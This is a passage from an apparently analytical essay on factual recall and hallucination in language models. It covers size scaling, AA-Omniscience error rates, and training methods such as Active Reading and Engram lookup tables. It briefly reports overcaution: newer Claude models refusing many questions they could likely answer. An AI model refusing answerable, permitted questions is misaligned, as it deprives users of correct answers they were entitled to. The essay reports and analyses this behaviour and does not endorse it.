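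The sorting makes this fit look a little better than it should. Bojie Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model in the series had answered them and a larger one hadn't. This was meant to remove ambiguous questions, but it also removes cases where a smaller model had learned a fact that a larger one hadn't. SimpleQA didn't go through this sorting, so it is an independent check. Among ten open models with published scores on it, size accounted for 90% of the variation. Ten models is a small sample, but the close match suggests that the relationship is real.

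Models of the same size can still score considerably differently. When Bojie Li estimated each model's size from its score, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. A threefold difference in size corresponds to nearly 8 points in score. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models with 70 billion parameters scored like models about four times as large, while its Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like a model with 18 billion. Any effect of training data, tokens per parameter or post-training is part of this variation.

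Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the study, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation and active parameters for only 41%. This suggests that these models store facts in all of their experts, including those idle for most tokens. The two counts tend to rise together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects.

### A famous bridge with an obscure opening year

Bojie Li also looked at which facts models know, measuring a subject's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Models gave the right name 30% of the time for obscure subjects and 73% of the time for prominent ones. They gave the right year 26% of the time for obscure subjects and 47% for prominent ones. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened.

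Questions about the opening years of bridges turned out to be 22 points harder than the bridges' prominence would predict. The founding years of academic journals were 20 points easier, probably because the web is full of citations that pair a journal's name with dates. (There were only 20 questions about bridges and 40 about journals, so both figures are rough.)

More training text about a popular subject may add few mentions of the rare facts about it. For example, doubling the training data doubles the number of times a bridge's opening year appears only if the new text mentions that year as often as the old text did.

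### Facts per parameter over time

Newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores for models of a fixed size have risen by about two points a month. According to a proposed rule called the Densing Law, the capability developers can fit into each parameter doubles every three and a half months.

Factual recall has not followed this pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that, across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by 0.13 points a month (interval −0.04 to 0.33). The Densing Law would imply a rise of 1.29 points a month.

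Over the whole period, the estimated total gain is about 4 points and the upper end of the interval is about 11, compared with 42 under the Densing Law. A model would gain roughly 11 points by becoming five times as large. The result therefore rules out an improvement as large as the one seen in reasoning, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

This is weak evidence against the idea that overtraining improves recall. Labs used far more text per active parameter in 2026 than in 2023. If small models had missed facts mainly because they had seen them too few times, and the new text had repeated those facts, recall at a given size should have risen noticeably. But much of the new text may have been code, mathematics and rewritten documents that contain few rare facts. Newer models also refuse more questions, which lowers their scores even if they know more. And the study measures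 the size of mixture-of-experts models by total parameters, and the amount of training text per total parameter has grown much less than the amount per active parameter.

### References that exist and references that don't

In May 2026, Smith and colleagues published a study of scholarly references that avoids the sorting problem, because they didn't choose topics according to whether larger models knew more about them. The 38 models they tested produced 8,913 references. A program called SourceVerify searched for each one in scholarly databases, compared details such as the title, authors and year, and deducted points for any that contradicted the record. Smith co-founded the service, so the other four researchers ran the comparison with human reviewers. The program agreed with the reviewers on 94% of ratings and never accepted an invented reference.

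Across 16 dense models, size accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of scholarly works on the topic accounted for another 18%. The total of 60% is lower than 91%, but it applies to single topics, with about ten references each. When the researchers averaged each model's scores over all 24 topics, size alone accounted for 79%.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so any given paper should have appeared about equally often in their training, and the larger model evidently retained more. At the bottom of the range, a model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

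This test measures recall well, but not how a model behaves when it is free to abstain. The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, and a model refused a topic only once. If a model has to answer, everything it doesn't know becomes an error, so a model that knows more will automatically make fewer errors.

### Why released models can't settle the best recipe

Both studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. A lab that trains a larger model usually uses more compute and may also use better data, so comparisons of released models rarely isolate the effect of adding parameters while training on less text to keep compute fixed.

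The Llama models are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, but they hold the training text constant, not the compute. The score that Smith and colleagues measured doubled from 0.32 at 8 billion parameters to 0.64 at 405 billion, and the larger model took about fifty times as much compute to train. These results don't show whether a 405-billion-parameter model trained on a fiftieth of the text would have beaten the smaller one.

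Models of the same size can score very differently, which is a reason not to read too much into token counts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, about the same as Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B scored only 0.05. Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens. If it used a similar amount for the small one, Qwen3 8B was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama but recalled far fewer references. Unless post-training accounts for the gap, the content of the text must have mattered more than the amount.

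Post-training affects recall scores. Hermes, a fine-tuned version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama, scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for the original. Smith and colleagues' fitted formula predicts a similar gain from making a model 50% larger.

The studies are more useful for estimating the size of the trade-off. Experiments at fixed compute suggest that the best model for factual questions is larger than the best model for loss by tens of percent at most. The line relating model size to score in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* implies that a model 10% larger scores 0.7 points higher and one 50% larger scores 2.8 points higher. These figures don't account for the larger model seeing each fact fewer times at fixed compute. A lab that sizes its model by average loss is therefore probably giving up less than three points of recall on this test. The test covers common facts as well as rare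 ones, so the drop in recall on the rarest facts alone could be different.

### Right and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis run AA-Omniscience, a test that counts right and wrong answers separately. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from academic and industry sources, and people review them. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that always abstains gets zero.

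In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder. Across 86 models, average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that models had memorized published answers.

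The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it has to be converted to get the error rate:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore gives 68 − 46, or 22, wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 69% of the 32 it doesn't get right (its hallucination rate). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the original questions, reports 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, so it gave 0.37 × 51, or about 19, wrong answers per 100.

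Google's Gemini 4 models behave very differently. Gemini 4 Argon answered only 50% of the original questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 15%, so it answered about 7.5% of them wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

The table also shows the score each model would get if a wrong answer lost three points instead of one. These scores could be off by a few points because the published numbers are rounded.

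| | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | original | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 | 27 |

The two models with the most knowledge score worst when errors are heavily penalized. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more when the question stated the penalty, and these two might do the same. The last column therefore shows their ordinary behavior, not the best they could do.

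The clearest comparisons are between models tested on the same version of the questions. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Argon and about 11 more wrong ones. Argon is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is better once a wrong answer does a little over half as much harm as a right answer does good.

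Argon is even more cautious on version 1.1, where its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%. It gives at most 4 wrong answers per 100, and its accuracy can't be much above 48%, because its net score would then put it in the top three. The new questions might explain the drop in hallucination rate, or Google may have changed the model.

The hallucination rate can also be misleading when a model knows a lot. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% on the original version, but it gave as many wrong answers per 100 questions as Fable 5.1 does on the new one. Fable answers 68 of every 100 questions correctly, compared with 16 for Haiku. Its hallucination rate is higher because the rate counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and Fable has fewer of those. Almost any user would be better off with Fable.

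### Hallucination depends on the developer more than on size

The evidence doesn't show that models guess less as they grow, which would make larger models more reliable in both respects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when they failed a question in the three hardest tiers. The rate was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and 98% to 99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1's recall was among the highest in the study. OpenAI's later GPT-5 nano and mini models, presumably much smaller than GPT-4.1, had rates of 3% to 4%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%.

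The models with the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience also follow no pattern. The tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original version, but on version 1.1 the two lowest rates belong to Gemini 4 models, which are among the most capable available.

Developers influence a model's caution mostly in post-training. Google's models became more cautious again after the change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Per 100 of the original questions, Gemini 4 Argon gave 5 fewer correct answers and about 15 fewer wrong ones than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

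Error rates also depend on the type of question. In Bojie Li's study, models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years but to less than 1% of questions about capitals. This is partly because capitals are better known, but also because any year near the right period looks plausible, so a model that doesn't know the answer can easily produce one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was about 50% on AA-Omniscience and as low as 10% in Li's study, so rates from different tests shouldn't be compared.

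Refusals also distort measurements of recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The newer model could probably have answered many of the questions it refused, since it is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge. Claude Opus scores also fell from version 4.6 to 4.8 as refusals increased. If the score measured only model size, Opus 4.8 would have about a quarter as many parameters as Opus 4.5.

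This means that accuracy follows size closely only among models that refuse at similar rates, and that some refusals deprive users of correct answers the model could have given.

#### How much each change is worth

The formula for the error rate can be used to roughly compare the effects of making a model more knowledgeable and making it more cautious. A model with Fable 5.1's figures would give about 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions if its accuracy rose by 10 points and its hallucination rate stayed at 69%. It would give 18 or 19 fewer if its accuracy stayed the same and its hallucination rate fell to Carbon's 11%.

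A model must be about four times as large to gain ten points of recall, according to Bojie Li's trend line. The slope may differ on AA-Omniscience, but the comparison suggests that a developer who wants fewer errors should start with post-training. A lab might gain about three points by sizing its model for facts instead of loss, which would remove only about two errors per 100 questions at Fable's hallucination rate.

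Once a model is cautious, greater knowledge mainly makes it more useful. At a hallucination rate of 11%, ten more points of accuracy would remove only about one error per 100 questions but turn roughly nine abstentions into correct answers. Any recall lost to the training recipe would therefore matter most after a developer has dealt with guessing.

### Failing easy questions

Some unreliability is unrelated to rare facts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy. The tasks include counting how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

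The Google DeepMind researchers grouped the prompts into 136 families of four closely related questions and had each model attempt them repeatedly. They compared a lenient measure, which requires the model to succeed at least once, with a strict one, which requires it to succeed every time. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. The best strict score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The least consistent model's scores on the two measures differed by 80 points.

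Small failure rates add up over several answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, and fails at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

These results make easy questions look harder for models than they usually are. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts. They took inspiration from mistakes that had spread on social media and looked for failures that would seem absurd. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so much of the test concerns what models can see in a picture.

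The leading models had the ability to handle the easy prompts but used it inconsistently, so a second attempt would often succeed. Extra reasoning also helped noticeably on text and symbolic tasks, though much less on pictures. But neither more attempts nor longer reasoning can supply a rare fact the model never learned, such as a bridge's opening year. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones.

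A lab could therefore improve its model's recall of rare facts without making it more consistent at counting mugs, and the reverse is equally possible, so a high score on one test is a poor reason to trust a model on the other.

Inconsistency on easy questions also complicates the check Kalai and colleagues used to detect missing knowledge, in which a model abstains if its two answers to a question disagree. Kelly and colleagues show that a model can give different answers even when it is capable of the right one. If the same happens with facts, the check will sometimes make a model abstain when it knows the answer. Nobody has measured how many of the correct answers removed by the check were lost for this reason.

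## What training for reliability would change

Post-training can make a model more cautious, but it adds few facts. A developer who wants a model to know more of the facts that matter has to change pretraining. The most direct way is to weight errors on those facts more heavily in the loss.

### Weighting facts by the cost of an error

Ordinary training weights each fact by its frequency. A reliability-weighted objective also multiplies each fact's loss by the cost of getting it wrong:

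weighted loss = Σ cᵢfᵢℓᵢ / Σ cᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often the training text states fact i, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on it, and cᵢ is a weight for how serious an error about it is. Text that states no particular fact goes into the same sum with a weight of 1. In ordinary training, every weight is 1.

The following example uses invented numbers.

| Fact | Appearances per trillion tokens | Cost of an error | Frequency × cost |
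|---|---|---|---|
| Release year of a popular film | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Opening year of a minor railway bridge | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A dangerous interaction between two drugs | 3 | 100 | 300 |

By frequency alone, the drug interaction comes last. Once the costs are included, it comes first.

The weights also change which facts a small model should store. In the earlier illustration, an 8-billion-parameter model should store a fact only if it appears at least 5.4 times per trillion tokens. Only the film meets that threshold under ordinary training. With the weights, the drug interaction meets it too, but the bridge still doesn't. A 70-billion-parameter model has a threshold of about 0.3, so it should store all three facts either way, and the weights affect only how fast it learns them.

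Multiplying a fact's loss by 100 probably helps less than showing the fact 100 times as often, although the two are equivalent in theory. Many training recipes cap the size of each weight update, and later text can overwrite one large update more easily than a hundred small ones spread over the run. Most practical methods therefore change how often the model sees a fact rather than the loss formula.

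### Why the weights are hard to set

Nobody has a list of how much harm each error does, and the harm varies with who is asking. If people ask about fact i at a rate qᵢ that differs from its frequency fᵢ in the training text, the right weight becomes cᵢqᵢ/fᵢ, where cᵢ is the harm from getting the fact wrong. The developer therefore also needs to know how often people ask about each fact.

Large weights also leave less of the objective for everything else, such as grammar, reasoning and code. If 1% of tokens get a weight of 100, they make up half of the objective.

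A second problem is finding the tokens that carry a fact. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", only the date does. Raising the weight of every high-loss token would work poorly, because typos and arbitrary word choices also have a high loss. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to mark facts so that they could leave the values out of the loss, and a developer could use the same marks to give those values more weight instead. A marking model with 1 billion parameters would need only about 3 × 10²² operations to read 15 trillion tokens, or about half a percent of the compute needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model on them.

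But a statement marked as a fact can still be false. Few other documents confirm or contradict rare claims, so giving an obscure page a large weight would teach the model the page's errors as thoroughly as its facts.

Training a model to memorize all text more strongly doesn't remove the need to choose which text to prioritize. *Memory Dial* (2026) tested a training setting that raises the pressure to memorize equally for all text. At a high setting, loss fell by 5.2 on common sequences and 5.3 on moderately common ones, so the gap between them barely narrowed.

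### Choosing the model size by its facts

The mildest change is to choose the model size using the loss on a fact-heavy validation set. By the earlier estimates, this would probably improve recall by less than three points. A model 50% larger would also cost 50% more to serve.

The method also depends on small models to predict the results of large ones. Gu and colleagues warn that this can fail for a small body of factual text. A small model may recall almost none of the facts at every setting the developer tries, so the developer can't tell at which setting a larger model would start to learn them.

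### Repeating and rewriting facts

The obvious way to help a model learn rare facts is to train it on them more often. Developers usually do this by repeating a good source, such as Wikipedia, word for word. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, tested a more varied method at Meta. A model reads a document and suggests ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking them to related facts or writing quiz questions. It then carries out each suggestion separately, and the output is used as training text.

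They compared this with simpler methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on the source documents for two sets of questions. One set was the SimpleQA questions with Wikipedia sources, and the other was about companies' financial filings. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | SimpleQA (Wikipedia part) | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 7% | 4% |
| Original documents, repeated | 16% | 18% |
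| Paraphrases | 26% | 44% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% | 44% |
| Active Reading | 63% | 66% |
| Active Reading, with the type of test described | 66% | 61% |
| None added, but documents supplied with each question | 66% | 85% |

(The second column covers only questions that ask for a piece of information. On the full set of financial questions, many of which need reasoning, Active Reading reached 27%, and supplying the documents reached 44%.)

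The text each method produced contained a similar number of the answers. Generated questions and answers covered the most, but the model learned less from them than from Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think the variety of the text made the difference, since paraphrases and quiz questions soon became repetitive and their benefit leveled off. The 8-billion-parameter model learned no better from text written by a 70-billion-parameter model than from text it had written itself.

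The score on the original questions fell substantially when the researchers included 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, even though the larger set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. They recovered the score by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and mixing in as much ordinary pretraining text as rewritten text. The higher learning rate damaged the model's existing abilities. The ordinary text helped repair that damage and also restored recall of the new facts, though the researchers couldn't fully explain the second effect.

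They then rewrote 6 million Wikipedia articles into a trillion tokens, or about 167,000 tokens per article. Starting from the same Llama model, they trained it for four passes over this text and a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

The 8 trillion tokens added about 53% to the small model's training compute, whereas Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model with about 50 times the compute of the small model's original training. Rewriting therefore raised recall of obscure Wikipedia facts with far less compute than adding parameters did. Part of the advantage comes from the test, since about 80% of SimpleQA's questions have a Wikipedia source. On TriviaQA, WikiExpert gained only 4 points, to 68.5%, while the larger Llama scored 82.7%. Lin and colleagues didn't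 train a comparison model on 8 trillion more tokens of ordinary text, and their results for WikiExpert cover factual recall, not code or reasoning.

By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a model DeepSeek released in September, describes filtering out poor machine translations and text written by weaker models. DeepSeek regards such text as "implicit duplication" because it mostly rewords existing information, and thinks it may do harm over a long training run. Rare facts need rewording, so a filter like this could remove some of their few extra exposures. But a filter aimed at poor text may leave careful rewriting alone.

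Repetition can also reduce false statements without adding new knowledge. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* found that false statements rise roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once, as Kalai and Vempala's theorem suggests. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training set, halved the false statements in some cases. This worked by making the model miscalibrated, so its probabilities became a worse guide to what is likely to be true. A developer who uses those probabilities to decide when the model should abstain might lose more from the miscalibration than they gain from the repetition.

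### When more repetition lowers recall

Training data can repeat facts too often. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, such as the capital of a region or the material of an object, and removed every paragraph that mentioned them from web text. They then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times, as a short sentence, and trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens.

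Recall rose with repetition, peaked and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had seen none of the inserted sentences. The researchers call the peak the memory collapse point. They fitted recall P at a given number of repetitions F with

P(F) = a × F^b × e^(−cF),

which has its maximum at F = b/c. Larger models recalled more at any given frequency but reached their peak after fewer repetitions. The Knowledge Infusion Scaling Law predicts the best number of repetitions from training compute C:

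F(C) = A/C^α + E.

A developer can fit the law to small models and use it to choose the number for a large one, instead of doing many expensive training runs.

However, the law can hold only for a fixed amount of text, because it depends on C alone. A larger model and a longer run both increase C, but the larger model lowers the best number of repetitions while the longer run raises it. When Lv and colleagues trained on 75 billion and 100 billion tokens, the best number went up because more text came between one repetition and the next.

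The collapse is also surprising because the models trained by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Lu and colleagues kept storing more as exposures rose to about 1,000. Crowding out doesn't explain it well either, because at 10 tokens per sentence, 10,000 repetitions of every fact make up less than 5% of the training text.

Identical wording may be one cause of the collapse at 10,000 repetitions. The model saw "The color of X is Y" thousands of times, but the test asked "What is the color of X?" and compared the probabilities of four answers. A model could learn the sentence so rigidly that it does badly on the question. Lv and colleagues tested varied wording, with up to 100 templates, and found little benefit except in the smallest models. They tested this at 100 repetitions, so it is unclear whether varied wording would prevent the collapse at 10,000.

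*FictionalQA* (2025) notes that removing duplicates from training text often improves a model's overall performance while reducing how much it memorizes. Repeating a whole source partly reverses these effects, which is a reason to repeat selected facts instead.

### Thresholds in the data mix

Below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, adding factual text teaches a model almost nothing and still harms its other abilities. When biographies made up 30% of its training text, their 410-million-parameter model scored an average of 2.1 points lower on five general tests, and its loss on web text rose by 0.05.

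Longer training can get around this, but it takes a lot of compute. As the biographies' share of the training data fell, the number of training steps a 70-million-parameter model needed to learn them grew exponentially or faster.

A better way is to devote the same share of text to fewer facts, as in the experiment that removed three quarters of the biographies. Keeping half of them worked better still, with the model recalling 37.5% of the full set, and keeping 56.25% raised recall to 39.8%. At 62.5%, recall dropped back to almost zero. Because the best setting is so close to the point where recall collapses, a developer who doesn't know exactly where that point is should keep well below it. The model also learns nothing about the people left out, so someone has to decide whom to omit.

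The other option is to state facts in fewer words. Gu and colleagues supplemented Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people with short entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept biographies at 10% of the training text and trained an existing 410-million-parameter model on the mixture. When the entries had a tenth as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and when they had three tenths as many, it learned 20 times as many. To protect the model's other abilities, they stopped training if the loss on general text rose by 0.05, which corresponds to a drop of about 2% on the general tests.

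These large gains required little added text. The smaller addition made up only about 1% of the mixture and roughly doubled how often each fact appeared. Based on the measured relation between model size and threshold frequency, a model would have to be about 1.8 times as large to halve the threshold instead. But the entries leave out everything else in a biography, such as why the person was famous.

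Skills also have thresholds. The researchers replaced the passages about slopes in a collection of mathematical text with worked examples. As the examples' share grew, small models went abruptly from failing to calculate the slope of a line to succeeding. So a developer who cuts mathematics to make room for facts could push a small model below the threshold for some skill, causing the model to lose that skill entirely. The average loss would barely reflect this if little of the validation text involved the skill.

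Facts in a real source like Wikipedia vary more in difficulty and frequency than those in these datasets. Gu and colleagues therefore expect the thresholds to be less visible across the whole source, but still to apply to each fact.

### When a model sees a fact

The order of the training text also matters, and changing it takes no extra compute. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it learned synthetic biographies. The model first learned general patterns, such as which universities are common. Its performance then plateaued at the level of a model that had no information about any individual. Only after this plateau did it begin to learn which university each person had attended.

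During the plateau, the model was building the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the place where it is needed. To check this, the researchers trained a new model using connections copied from a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau's length grew with the number of people to the power of 0.81, so doubling the number of people made it about 75% longer.

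When a few people appear often in the training data, the plateau is shorter, because the model sees enough of them to build the connections. After the plateau, an even distribution is better, because the rarest people are the last to be learned. The researchers got both benefits by training on a small group first and then on everyone. The model ended up with more knowledge than under any fixed distribution they tried, especially when there were many people to learn. If the first group is too small, the model overfits to it.

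Shortening the plateau may save little in a commercial model, which probably builds these connections early in a run of trillions of tokens. Moving rare facts away from the start of training would be more useful, because the model studied retained almost nothing about individuals from before the plateau ended.

The best time to present facts during training is less clear. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through. It also cites evidence that they memorize text near the end best and gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. Both can be true if models learn early text well but later training overwrites it. Repeating a fact throughout training, including near the end, would suit both findings. But space near the end is limited, and facts placed there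 displace code or mathematics that might also benefit.

Teaching a model new facts after pretraining works less well than teaching them during it. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a pretrained model on biographies of new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. They also found that as the model learned about the people in its training data, it began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never seen.

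### Built-in lookup memory

More room for facts need not mean more computation per token. Memory layers, an older idea that Meta has tested at scale, add a large table of learned entries, from which the model picks a few that match its current state. DeepSeek's version, Engram, is simpler. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. (They are not the team behind *The FACTS Leaderboard*.)

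At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, and uses fixed formulas to turn each sequence into several addresses in the table. The model combines the vectors stored at those addresses, and a gate multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1. This number is close to 0 when the result doesn't fit the context, for instance because two phrases share an address, and is highest for familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great". Looking up an address takes the same amount of computation however large the table is.

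Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with a version in which they replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with a table. Both models had 26.7 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had the same experts as the second and a table about three times as large.

| | No table | 5.7-billion-parameter table | 18.5-billion-parameter table |
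|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| Code (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

The table improved performance on factual tasks less than it improved reasoning. Cheng and colleagues explain the gain in reasoning by showing that an ordinary model uses several early layers to recognize that a string of tokens names, for example, Diana, Princess of Wales. The table supplies this at once, which leaves more layers for other work. In their comparison, the fifth layer of the model with a table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one.

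When they switched off the table in a trained model, it kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts. However, the TriviaQA score could also have fallen because the model no longer recognized names, which would prevent it from recalling facts about those people wherever the facts were stored. They also caution that the model was never trained to work without the table.

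A lookup table adds capacity but doesn't increase how often the model sees each fact, which may be why PopQA scores barely changed. The entry for a rare name changes only when that name, or another phrase with the same address, appears in training. The entry should therefore be overwritten less than ordinary parameters are, but the model still has very few examples to learn from.

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a full-sized model, which has 552 billion ordinary parameters and a 196-billion-parameter table, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Before post-training, it matched the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MMLU-Pro's exam questions (74.1% against 73.5%) and beat it on HumanEval (79.4% against 76.8%). On SimpleQA Verified, it scored 42.3%, compared with 55.2% for V4-Pro and 30.1% for the smaller V4-Flash. The gap with V4-Pro contradicts DeepSeek's claim that the two models have comparable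 world knowledge, at least for obscure facts.

The two older models' scores allow a rough estimate of how much the table contributed. A line through those scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 39.7% for a model with 552 billion parameters (the new model without the table) and 44.2% for one with 748 billion (the new model with it). The new model's actual score is about halfway between, which is roughly what the line predicts if half of the table's parameters are counted. The table may have contributed less than this suggests, because the new model also trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 12 trillion more than either older model.

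Lookup tables add little to the work of running a model. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory, outside the AI chip, the model generated text only 1.9% to 2.8% more slowly. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes the design as heavy on storage and light on computation, which lets several machines share one pool of cheaper memory. The difficulty is mostly in engineering. *NGM* (2026) points out that such tables need training of their own and often special systems for fetching entries in time. Even so, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family have both released models with lookup tables, which *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) examines.

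### What the same compute buys

The studies used different models and tests, so their gains can't be ranked directly. But they show how much extra training compute each method needs and what its risks are.

| Method | Measured effect on facts | Extra training compute | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Reading, 8 billion parameters | SimpleQA from 7.3% to 23.5% | About 53% | Needs as much ordinary text; effect on code unreported |
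| Compact entries, 410 million | Up to 20 times as many facts | None | Up to about 2% on general tests |
| Fewer facts in the mix, 410 million | Recall from near 0% to 40% | None | Omitted facts are lost |
| Small group first, 44 million | More knowledge by the end of training | None | Overfitting if the group is too small |
| Engram, 27 billion | TriviaQA up 1.9 points, PopQA up 0.2 | None | None found on reasoning or code; more complex to run |

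None of these methods requires a developer to give up the compute-optimal model size. Giving facts more weight might increase the best size, since Roberts and colleagues found that the best model size for a skill grew with that skill's share of the text. But the bottom of an IsoFLOP curve is so flat that a model of the old size would probably perform almost as well.

At Chinchilla's compute budget, a developer can add many exposures to chosen facts while raising the loss only slightly. Suppose the developer picks 10 million important facts and states each in 100 different sentences of 20 tokens. That is 20 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the 1.33 trillion in the loss-optimal run. Replacing that much ordinary text raises the predicted loss by about 0.0004. Making the model 50% larger with the same compute raises it by 0.0016 and removes a third of every fact's exposures. In Lu and Zhang's experiments,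 100 exposures were enough for about 80% recall even in very small models, so adding the sentences is the better choice for any fact on the list.

This works only for a limited list of facts, because treating a billion facts the same way would take 2 trillion tokens, more than the whole training run. A lab with 15 trillion tokens could use 13% of them for these facts, but storing the facts would take the 5 billion parameters estimated earlier. An 8-billion-parameter model would have little room left for anything else, so its developer would have to shorten the list, enlarge the model, add a lookup table or leave most of the facts to a search tool.

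## What would make labs pay for reliability

Most ways of making a model more reliable take more compute or memory, or make the model abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. A lab makes up for these losses only if users notice the improvement and pay more or stay longer. Many users never find out whether an answer was right, because a wrong opening year for a bridge, for example, looks just like a right one.

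### When a more reliable model pays for itself

Suppose a change avoids w wrong answers and adds r correct ones per 1,000 factual questions, at a cost of k. If a wrong answer does harm worth h and a correct answer is worth v, the change is worthwhile overall when

hw + vr > k.

The lab receives only a share s of that value, through higher prices, more customers or fewer legal claims. It therefore profits only when

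s(hw + vr) > k.

The numbers in this example are invented. A wrong answer does $1 of harm, a correct one is worth 20 cents, and one query in ten is a factual question. The larger model costs an extra 80 cents per 1,000 queries, including those about code or grammar, so it costs an extra $8 per 1,000 factual questions. Search costs extra only when the model uses it.

| Change | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers added | Value to users | Added cost | Share the lab must capture |
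|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 20 | 30 | $26 | $8 | 31% |
| Search | 120 | 100 | $140 | $10 | 7% |
| More abstention | 100 | −20 | $96 | $0.10 | 0.1% |

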